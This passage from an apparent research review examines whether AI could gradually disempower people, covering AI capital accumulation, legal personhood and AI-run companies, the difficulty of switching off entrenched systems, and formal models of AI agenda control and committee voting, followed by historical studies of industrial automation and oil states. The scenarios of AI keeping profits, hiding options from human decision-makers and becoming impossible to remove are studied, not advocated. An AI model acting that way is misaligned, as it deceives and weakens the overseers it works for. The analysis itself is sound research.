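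Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that only "discretionary property", which its holders can invest as they choose, can give them political power, so even property that supports its owner comfortably may bring none. Claassen also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who holds that the very rich in democracies now rely on the state bureaucracy to defend their property rather than defending it themselves. A billionaire's ownership is therefore only as secure as the offices that record and enforce it, and AI might come to run those offices too.

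### Whether owners keep their share during fast growth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that people could start out owning everything, suffer no theft or violence, and still end up with a tiny share of the wealth. In a fast-growing economy, much of the most valuable property is new. Before the Industrial Revolution, wealth was mostly farmland, which factories and railways later overtook. Someone who owns all of today's land and companies does not automatically own whatever becomes valuable next.

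Investors can try to protect themselves by buying a little of everything, as index funds do. But these funds mostly hold large, established companies, while much of the growth comes from young ones, some of which need little outside money. Investors also cannot tell how much a new kind of business could afford to pay them. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could charge a farmer nearly the whole surplus as rent, but had little idea what a cotton mill on that field might earn, so the mill owner kept most of the gain. If AI systems ran the new businesses and could keep some of the profits, they would build up their own capital in the same way.

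Millidge adds that even if only 1 per cent of the value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks towards zero. The speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. In an invented example, people start with all the wealth, everyone reinvests everything, and total wealth doubles in each round. Some of the returns on people's capital leak to AI systems, which keep the returns on their own capital.

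| Part of people's returns that leaks to AI | People's share of wealth after ten doublings, with no tax | Long-run share if people collect half of AI's returns in tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% |

Without the tax, people's share falls towards zero in every row, but with a 1 per cent leak it takes about 138 doublings to halve. With a 50 per cent leak, people hold only 6 per cent of the wealth after ten doublings, but they are still about 58 times richer than at the start because total wealth has grown roughly a thousandfold. With a tax, the share settles at t/(t + l), where t is the tax rate and l is the leak, however fast the economy grows. A tax that people can collect therefore keeps their share from falling towards zero, but it is unclear whether governments could go on collecting it from the systems that do most of their work.

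Millidge's forecast is milder than his title suggests. He expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, with people living much better than they do now, and thinks their political power will probably outlast their economic power. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also conceded that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

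Owners have limited power over the companies they own, which is a more serious problem for the control reply. Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders, who may own shares in hundreds of companies and usually intervene only to prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects AI-run companies to be even harder to follow, so people could lose effective control long before they lost their majority of the shares, and taxation would not solve this.

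### The decline of the aristocracy

Millidge's main historical example is the feudal aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when industrialisation began and still lost its dominance. Duvenaud applies the example to England in the Wiblin interview, saying that the landed families had political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet largely failed to share in the new wealth and ended up a little poorer in absolute terms.

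English landowners fared better than this. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines towards Manchester, and other landed families grew rich from minerals or from land under growing cities. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, roughly a century after industrialisation began. Their heaviest losses came later, when cheap imported grain drove down farm rents and governments taxed large inheritances.

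It is harder to say how their descendants have done. TLIO's *The UK's 50 biggest landowners revealed* repeats an estimate from the magazine *Country Life* that the aristocracy still owns a third of Britain, but gives no method for it. Some commenters under Millidge's post think the heirs have done very well. Others reply that England had only 168 peers in 1707, so looking at today's titled families leaves out most of the class that once lived on rents. Land itself has kept its value. *Owning the Future*, from the British think tank IPPR, valued UK land at £5 trillion, more than half the country's net worth, after a more than fivefold rise since 1995. But ordinary homeowners hold much of that wealth, so the figure is weak evidence of how the aristocracy's descendants have done.

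The aristocracy lost political power. After 1911, the House of Lords could no longer veto a budget. The aristocracy's great wealth outlasted its control of the state, which supports Millidge's broader point. But the people who displaced the landowners could own factories, vote and sit in Parliament, and AI systems have no legal right to do any of these things.

One commenter under Millidge's post describes a closer analogy to people having AI that is both faithful and competitive, in which aristocrats who held a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted entirely to enriching them. Such aristocrats would probably have kept their share. The original example is therefore better evidence that some owners lose out to others than that humans as a whole would lose ownership of AI that serves them faithfully.

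Duvenaud also mentions kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads, a clear case of nominal control. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, although the formal power still exists, and the tax authority still collects money in the King's name. But as another LessWrong commenter objected, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs accepted a smaller role. Much of the change came through armed conflict, which makes it a better precedent for a takeover than for gradual erosion.

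### What the law reserves for people

In law, only a person can own property or make a contract. The term covers human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and organisations such as companies. An AI system is neither, so whatever it earns belongs to somebody else. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU might one day create a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. A US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor must be a natural person, in cases over patent applications that named an AI system as the inventor.

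Some American states have gone further and explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

*Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that if AIs may own capital, they will end up controlling all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them. If that is right, the ban on AI ownership could be among the most valuable legal protections people have. In most places, though, the legislature could remove it by an ordinary vote, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* expects that AIs with their own goals might ask for the right to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims.

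Company law also reserves certain positions for people. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and the United Kingdom requires at least one director to be. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

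The people who formally make a decision may exercise little judgement of their own. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duty by approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly informing themselves about its value. The following year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness, and many did. A board that reads an AI system's recommendation, asks a few questions and approves it may therefore have full legal authority, face little personal risk and contribute almost nothing to the decision.

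The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring effective control. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, reject or reverse its results, and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people from physical features such as faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

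*Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly requires that human choices actually determine the outcome. For example, a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis must be able to change it, and the hospital must then act on the changed version. The paper also warns that overly complex displays can weaken people's ability to decide, though finding out how often overseers actually correct a machine takes experiments.

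Some of the best legal evidence for the control reply is a 2023 ruling on credit scores, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered what had determined a result as well as who had formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts, and lenders then decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender relied heavily on it.

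Both the Act and the SCHUFA ruling concern particular uses of AI, but the erosion hypothesis concerns the combined effect of many uses. A bank could appoint a competent overseer for each of its forty AI systems, comply with every rule, and still become unable to operate without the systems. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, where Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be especially strong.

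### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that software could gain many of the powers of a legal person through a limited liability company, whose founders can write most of its rules. The founder would sign an agreement committing the company to do whatever the software decides, give the company some assets, and then resign as its only member. If the company continued to exist, it could own property and go to court even though it had no human owner. A state law denying personhood to AI would not clearly prevent this, because the legal person would be the company.

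Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, dispute Bayern's reading. In Delaware, for example, a company that loses its last member must normally close unless someone takes that member's place within a set period. Bayern thinks founders could avoid such rules in some states, perhaps by having two companies own each other. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that jurisdictions compete to attract company registrations, so one permissive jurisdiction could supply these companies to the rest of the world. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed some companies to entrust part of their management to software, though those companies still have members.

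An AI system with money might need only a person who lends it a bank account and signs whatever it produces. British law recognises a "shadow director", someone who secretly runs a company by giving instructions that its official directors usually follow. But a shadow director must be a person, so the term does not cover software that a board habitually obeys. Legislators could easily close this gap, and the people behind the arrangement would still be liable under ordinary law if they were discovered.

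### The power to switch AI off

Legal authority over an AI system is useful only if somebody can stop the system. A customer can stop using it, and a developer that runs it on its own servers can withdraw access. The operator of a data centre can close the developer's account or cut the power, and a court or regulator can order any of them to act. None of these steps requires the AI's consent. A model is much harder to withdraw after its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone may have kept a copy.

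Italy used one of these powers in 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that people made more use of tools for getting around the block. The order was effective against the company, and its economic cost was small and brief, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time.

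An AI system becomes harder to remove as people reorganise their work around it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux writes that people might be unable to take back control because they have lost skills and because AI would be hard to remove from many decision-making structures.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a week. In the first year, AI handles 10,000 of them, and staff could take these back by working overtime. Ten years later, the remaining staff can handle only 10,000. If the agency switches the system off and needs 18 months to rebuild its workforce at a steady pace, about 3.5 million claims pile up. If the system wrongly refuses 2,000 people a week, leaving it on for those 18 months harms about 156,000 people, and a humane minister might well choose that over the backlog.

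The minister would do better to keep the system running while the agency trains new staff, and then switch it off. This avoids the backlog, but it costs 18 months of extra salaries and does not help the people refused in the meantime. Dependence has delayed the switch-off without making it impossible. The delay could become permanent if nobody was left who could teach the work, or if no government would pay for two workforces at once. The agency might also buy a better system from another supplier, which would help claimants but leave the agency just as dependent on AI.

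Switching off many systems at once is harder still, because the first firm to disconnect its own may lose customers to the others. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can stop work on its most capable models, but the pauses mainly affected training and testing, which few outsiders depended on.

### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure loss of control before it becomes irreversible. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive over a choice if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are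 distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

The simplest way for people to lose influence in the model is disenfranchisement, in which fewer of them take part in decisions. If a committee shrinks from five people to three, the smallest majority falls from three people to two. AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power. The table shows its effect on a five-seat committee that decides by three votes. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions.

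| AI seats | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI seats and three human seats, every majority still needs a human. But if the AIs always vote alike, they need to persuade only one of the three humans, while the humans can overrule them only by being unanimous. If a third seat goes to an AI, the AIs can decide alone and the humans can't pass anything without AI support. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same; only their composition changes. The law might bar AI from holding seats, but a human member who always votes as an AI system recommends has the same effect.

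People can also lose influence through agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach them. Suppose that all five members are human again and are deciding the future of the benefits agency. Four of them would most like to train enough staff to run it by hand, but the AI system that prepares the meeting offers only a choice between expanding the present system and buying a larger one. The committee votes five to nil for expansion, even though most members would have preferred the option left off the list. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people would not know what the AI had left out.

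An AI system could even control the result without hiding anything. Suppose that two members rank three plans in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the committee votes on two plans at a time and keeps the winner, the order of the votes determines the outcome:

- A against B, then the winner against C: C wins.
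- B against C, then the winner against A: A wins.
- C against A, then the winner against B: B wins.

This works only if members vote for the plan they prefer at each stage, without anticipating the next vote. Human officials have always had this kind of power over committees, and the usual safeguards, such as letting members add options and choose the order of voting, should help against AI too. They will help less if members ask the same AI system which options to add.

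Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People could still be in control in that state. For example, a committee of five humans that requires unanimity has only one minimal decisive coalition, which is all five members. The end state is a warning about AI only if the coalition consists of AIs, as Boudreaux assumes when he says that the AIs would then have to decide to give power back.

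Even if AIs held three of the committee's five seats, the loss of control would not be permanent if a human parliament could change the membership. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, and tests of whether organisations could restore human decision-making. For this committee, such a test would have to establish whether parliament could remove the third AI, who would take over its work, and how long they would need to learn it.

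## Historical studies: whether earlier automation strengthened institutions

The precedent reply appeals to history because people have lost ground to machines before and later regained it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) nearly states this reply. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and predicts long-run growth after a transition in which many people lose their jobs before most people benefit. It adds that the outcome depends more on the institutions governing a technology than on the technology itself. This history is reassuring about AI only if industrial machines left institutions stronger and whatever caused the improvement would operate again.

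An institution can become stronger without serving people better. Historians can distinguish the two partly by looking at who may vote, what the law allows workers to do and forbids employers from doing, how much the state spends on people who cannot support themselves, and how well it can tax and administer. Voting rights and labour law directly affect people's influence. The ability to tax and administer is more ambiguous, since a government can use it to pay pensions or to imprison people.

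### Engels' pause

Britain industrialised first, so it has the longest record. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares what British workers produced with what their wages could buy. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described English workers' misery in an 1845 book.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

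The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while profits' share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40. Labour regained its old share only around 1900.

Economic historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did, though Allen finds Clark's wage and output figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that the purchasing power of wages lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, but not when measured against the prices of what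 they bought. If Crafts is right, the pause is weaker evidence that owners took the gains, although the stable labour share did not make families who spent most of their income on food any better off.

The reason wages recovered matters more for AI than the size of the lag. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen and says that wages stagnated because workers had too little bargaining power. In *Engels' pause*, Allen instead argues that new technology raised profits by increasing the demand for capital, that owners reinvested much of those profits, and that wages began to rise with productivity once enough capital had accumulated.

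Suppose a district has 100 weavers but only 60 looms. An extra weaver adds very little output, so wages stay low. If the owners reinvest their profits until there are 120 looms, weavers become scarce and can ask for higher pay. In this account wages can recover without any new law or union, so higher wages after 1840 are not by themselves evidence that institutions had improved. The recovery also depends on looms needing weavers. If looms ran themselves, the owners could keep adding them without running short of labour.

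Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that AI could end this need for workers. People have often expected that too early. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that in 1927 the US labour secretary, James Davis, asked whether mechanisation simply dispensed with workers. But it also cites preliminary evidence that AI can affect both routine and non-routine mental work, and displaced workers have usually moved into the non-routine kind.

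### Factory laws, unions and the vote

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and children made up much of its workforce. Parliament limited the hours of pauper apprentices in cotton mills in 1802 and those of other children in 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. The Factory Act of 1833, passed 62 years after the Cromford mill opened, was the first to provide for paid inspectors, with four for the whole country. It barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week.

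| Measure | Early industrial Britain | First major change | Later, broader change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | At most 3% of the English population | 1832: about 4–6% | 1918: nearly all men over 21, most women over 30 |
| Labour law | Ban on unions from 1799 to 1824 | 1833: inspectors for textile mills | 1867: limits on hours in most factories |
| Social spending | Relief from the local parish | 1834: harsher conditions for relief | 1908: state pensions from age 70 |
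| Taxation | Income tax in wartime only | 1842: peacetime income tax | 1909: higher rates on the largest incomes |

By 1918 all four measures had improved greatly, as the precedent reply implies. But they improved at different times, and one of them got worse first. The Poor Law of 1834 set up a central commission to supervise parish relief, which made the state better at administration. The commission was meant to make relief so unpleasant that only the desperate would ask for it, mainly by requiring them to enter a workhouse, and spending on relief fell by roughly a third within a few years.

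The Factory Acts protected women and children, who had no vote. Mill workers campaigned for the Acts with the help of evangelical reformers such as Lord Ashley, and landowners in Parliament could support rules that cost them nothing. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that the 1833 Act mainly sped up a decline in child labour that rising incomes and better machinery had already begun. If so, machines may also have weakened opposition to the law, because mills that needed fewer children could comply more cheaply.

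*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) links the growth of unions to routine factory work and also mentions later reforms that weakened their bargaining power. Hundreds of people doing similar jobs in one building could organise more easily than craftsmen in scattered workshops. But an employer could also use machines to get rid of a union. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of Cyrus McCormick, a Chicago maker of harvesting machines who was fighting the iron moulders' union in the 1880s. McCormick installed pneumatic moulding machines so that he could do without the union's members, even though the machines were no cheaper than the skilled men.

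### The Swing riots

The clearest evidence that machines provoked political unrest comes from English farms. Labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the violence spread to 45 counties. Many of the threatening letters farmers received were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure.

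In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They located machines using farm surveys and advertisements in sixty regional newspapers, then matched the locations to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

This comparison alone could mislead, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and some other factor may have led to both machine use and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay in Britain was bad for wheat. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots after 1830, but they had not been calmer beforehand. Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more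 riots, based on the differences in machine use that soil explains.

That figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one, so each machine in the data may stand for several. Machines were also only part of the cause. Voth told the American Economic Association that the trigger for the unrest mattered less than the conditions that let it spread. Bad harvests and the enclosure of common land had already made many labourers poorer.

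The association between machines and riots was also about a third as strong near manufacturing towns as elsewhere, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. If AI displaced people in most occupations at once, they would have fewer other jobs to move to, and the backlash that Jedlička expects could be more severe.

The army eventually suppressed the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of the study, the discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines*, also reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. If that is right, the riots delayed mechanization even though the army suppressed them. The published article does not repeat this finding.

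### The Reform Act of 1832

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, use the same riots to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolution. The timing suited this test unusually well, because most of the riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on widening the vote. The Whigs and a few Radicals favoured reform, and the Tories opposed it. The rioters had no union or party behind them and few clear political demands, so reformers had probably not steered the violence towards places that already supported reform.

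Aidt and Franck counted riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the two elections, allowing for earlier support for the Whigs and for differences in local economies and voting rules. Each additional riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. The reformers' share was 11 to 16 points higher in constituencies with more than one riot nearby than in similar constituencies with one or none. In the 1830 election, before the violence began, the places that later saw riots had not favoured the Whigs significantly more than other places.

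The average share of seats won by reformers rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck's most cautious estimate is that the riots caused about half of this rise. However, multiplying 0.47 points per riot by the average of 9.5 riots per constituency gives about 4.5 points, closer to a third of the rise. Either contribution could have been decisive, since the first reform bill had passed its main vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. The Lords rejected a later version but gave way in 1832 after further unrest in the towns.

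In a later study, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) examine the members of parliament who cast those votes in March 1831. They find that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part, and that some members backed the bill because their own counties would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a voter who had watched a neighbour's haystacks burn may have reacted more strongly than a politician in London. On these findings, though, fear was only one of several causes of the reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

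The Act roughly doubled the electorate, but most of the new voters owned or rented fairly valuable property, and the labourers who had rioted gained nothing. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a Poor Law that made their relief harsher. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884, more than fifty years after the machine-breaking.

The riots nevertheless count against one simple version of the erosion argument. Labourers had become less useful to farmers but could still frighten the people who governed them, and losing winter work gave them more reason to try. People can therefore lose their economic importance and keep the power to disrupt. Whether they would keep it with advanced AI depends on how hard it is to repress them, which in 1830 required human soldiers.

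### Whether being needed protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers another explanation of why institutions improved. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive because they needed their people. Rulers wanted educated workers and willing taxpayers, so they built schools and extended rights. The paper adds that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

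But needing people can also be a reason to keep them from leaving, and workers benefited from being scarce only if they were free to take a better offer. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labour was scarce. Serfdom faded in much of western Europe, while landlords in much of the east tightened it over the following centuries. Industrial Britain used a milder form of compulsion. Until 1875, an employer could have workers jailed for leaving before their contracts ended, and the economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions became more common where demand for labour rose.

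The cotton plantations of the American South provide a more direct test, because the need for labour fell there while voting rights, the law and federal spending were also changing. Alston and Ferrie (1999) describe an unwritten bargain that lasted from the Civil War until planters mechanised. Planters gave workers benefits in kind, above all protection from violence, in return for loyal service. The bargain was valuable to Black workers largely because the law gave them so little protection. Planters gained workers who stayed longer and needed less supervision.

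Public welfare threatened this arrangement, since a worker with a government pension would need the planter less. Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* that Southern legislators resisted the welfare programmes of the 1930s, including old-age and unemployment insurance, for this reason. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, although historians disagree about how much Southern pressure contributed to this.

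Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that the mechanisation of the cotton harvest in the 1950s changed planters' interests. Planters with a mechanical picker no longer had to keep a large workforce loyal all year, so they had little reason to keep blocking federal programmes. They may even have welcomed the programmes, because public welfare relieved them of any duty to support old and poor workers. Congress made food stamps permanent in 1964, and in 1965 it created Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for the health care of old and poor people.

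In this case, public protection grew as employers' need for workers fell. The erosion hypothesis would suggest the reverse if need were all that mattered. The planters had used their power to block programmes that other Americans wanted, and mechanisation ended this obstruction. The owners of automated companies might similarly lose interest in keeping welfare low, since they would no longer worry that it made people less willing to work for them. They would still have a reason to resist the taxes that paid for it.

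However, mechanisation could only remove an obstacle to the programmes, which still needed political support. That came from Northern politicians, whose voters included many Black families who had moved to cities where they could vote. The civil rights movement was also transforming Southern politics. Because these changes happened at the same time, nobody can say precisely how much the cotton picker contributed.

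Displaced workers had little say in the spread of the cotton picker, and Heinicke and Grove found that Southern customs and laws did very little to slow it. People whom local employers no longer needed could also lose food aid. In 1962, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing federal surplus food, on which more than 20,000 people relied in winter, while civil rights workers were helping Black residents register to vote. Distribution resumed the next year because the federal government, which was more powerful than the county and did not answer to the planters, pressed for it.

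### Protections for people with little leverage

Many countries created expensive rights for old and disabled people, who would have received little if only useful workers were protected. Britain introduced state pensions in 1908, paying up to five shillings a week to poor people over seventy without requiring contributions. Most of the first recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. The recipients also could not strike, and employers did not depend on their work.

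But old people benefited partly from the leverage of younger workers. Trade unions campaigned for the pension, and younger workers gained from it because many were supporting their parents and expected to grow old themselves. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped the pension law of 1889 would attach workers to the state and draw them away from socialism.

Disabled Americans, who had little economic leverage, won their rights more directly. A 1973 law banned discrimination against them in federally funded programmes, but successive administrations failed to issue the regulations needed to put it into effect. In April 1977, more than a hundred disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed the regulations. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended protection to private employers and businesses. When the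 Supreme Court later interpreted disability so narrowly that many people lost their cases, Congress passed a law in 2008 to reverse the effect.

These cases are good evidence that a group can be protected without being economically necessary. Votes, relatives, public sympathy and the courts can provide much of that protection. But the states that granted these rights still depended economically on other people, who cared about pensioners and disabled people or feared being in the same position. Under full automation, there might be no such people, and everyone would have to rely on votes and sympathy.

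Judging only from the groups that succeeded would also be misleading. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of whom officials had classed as mentally disabled. Nazi Germany, then one of the world's most industrialised countries, murdered at least 200,000 disabled people, and its propaganda emphasised what they cost the state. Lack of usefulness did not make such crimes inevitable, since other industrial countries did not commit them on that scale. But the victims had almost no means of resisting once a government decided they were a burden.

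### Competition between unequal states

All of these cases concern people who wanted better treatment from their own governments. Competition between governments can also decide which institutions survive, and it need not favour the ones that treat people best. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that some technologies helped unequal states outcompete others. A state that gains wealth or military power from such a technology can conquer its rivals or push them into copying it, even if most of the people involved would prefer the older institutions.

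Early farming illustrates how this could work. Grain is easy to store and tax, so a ruler who seized part of the harvest could feed soldiers and officials who grew nothing themselves. Neighbouring bands of hunters might have lived more equally but been unable to defend their land against such an army. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises the political scientist Carles Boix's related theory that the form of government depends on who gains from military technology. Technology that favours looters, such as warriors on horseback, tends to produce monarchies, which are usually more unequal. Boix thinks inequality appeared before the state did, so governments may have entrenched it without creating it.

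Competition also shaped the modern state. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that states with sovereign control over a defined territory had advantages over other forms of organisation. They could standardise weights and measures within their borders and were better able to wage war. Other forms, such as leagues of trading cities, eventually disappeared. This process did not require territorial states to treat their subjects better.

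The pressure to keep up appears to affect technology as well as institutions. *Technological change and the international system* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by rivals that modernise first. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that countries will find it hard to stay behind in AI, and counts against Jedlička's expectation that they will keep adopting it at different speeds.

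The argument of MacInnes and colleagues suggests that industrial states that educated their people and won their loyalty may have succeeded partly because the technology of the time made doing so an advantage. A technology that gave an advantage to states that needed fewer people could favour other institutions. History does not establish that AI is such a technology. The ancient examples are also much harder to check than the British ones, because archaeologists rarely have records of the losing side's institutions. But given this argument, the precedent reply cannot simply assume that technical progress pushes all institutions in the same direction.

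### How much the record can support

There are few cases to generalise from. Suppose an observer counts steam, electricity and computers as three waves of automation and judges that each left institutions stronger. Even if each wave had only a one-half chance of doing so, three improvements in a row would occur one time in eight. An observer who began by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely should now put the probability that the next wave will strengthen institutions at 80 per cent. If the observer counts the computer age as a failure because unions declined and inequality grew, the probability falls to 60 per cent. Both figures assume that AI belongs to the same series, which is what the two sides dispute.

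Industrial countries copied one another's laws, traded with one another and fought in the same wars, so studying twenty of them provides less evidence than twenty independent cases would. The conclusion also depends on which countries and dates are chosen. Britain looks like a success if the study ends in 1918, but much less so if it ends in 1840. Germany had strong unions and a democratic constitution in 1930 but neither by the end of 1933, although its factories were as advanced as before.

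The British record also shows how slow adaptation can be. Britain introduced factory inspectors 62 years after Cromford opened, gave unions secure legal status after a century, and introduced state pensions after 137 years. Most of those who eventually benefited were the grandchildren and great-grandchildren of the people who had been harmed. Employers still needed the labour of workers who fell into poverty in 1810, so those workers' descendants had something to bargain with. If AI replaced most workers, later generations might lose that bargaining power during an equally long delay.

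Governments may now react sooner. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, questions the usual assumption that the political response begins only after machines have displaced workers. It argues that institutions, managers and organised workers can shape what a technology does while it is still spreading, as well as compensate the losers afterwards.

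But early attention does not guarantee help. Britain had perhaps 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, when power looms were beginning to replace them. In 1834 and 1835, parliamentary select committees took evidence from weavers about their distress, and a royal commission spent four years on their case. The commission rejected a minimum wage and advised weavers to keep their children out of the trade. By the early 1860s, only a few thousand handloom weavers were left.

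## Statistical comparisons: what happens when governments need their people less

Britain's handloom weavers lost their value to employers, but the state that failed to help them still needed taxpayers and soldiers. Researchers have also compared governments that need their people much less with those that need them more. A state that sells oil needs fewer taxpayers, a state with precise modern weapons needs fewer soldiers, and a region with many industrial robots needs fewer of its voters to work in factories.

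### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and only a few of its people do the work that produces that income. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites these states as real examples of the independence from citizens that it expects AI to give governments.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes several ways oil might keep an authoritarian government in power. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how he spends it. He can also buy support with public jobs and subsidies, prevent business groups and associations from becoming independent, and pay for larger security forces. Oil can also make a country rich without giving many people the education and specialised jobs that usually help them organise.

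Not everyone accepts the tax part of this account. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East had often caused revolts but not demands for democracy. Saudi Arabia's recent history fits his view. The government introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and raised it to 15 per cent in 2020, and the country still has no elected national parliament. If Waterbury is right, paying taxes gives people less influence than this account implies, so they would lose less of it when a government stopped needing the money.

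### The dispute over oil and democracy

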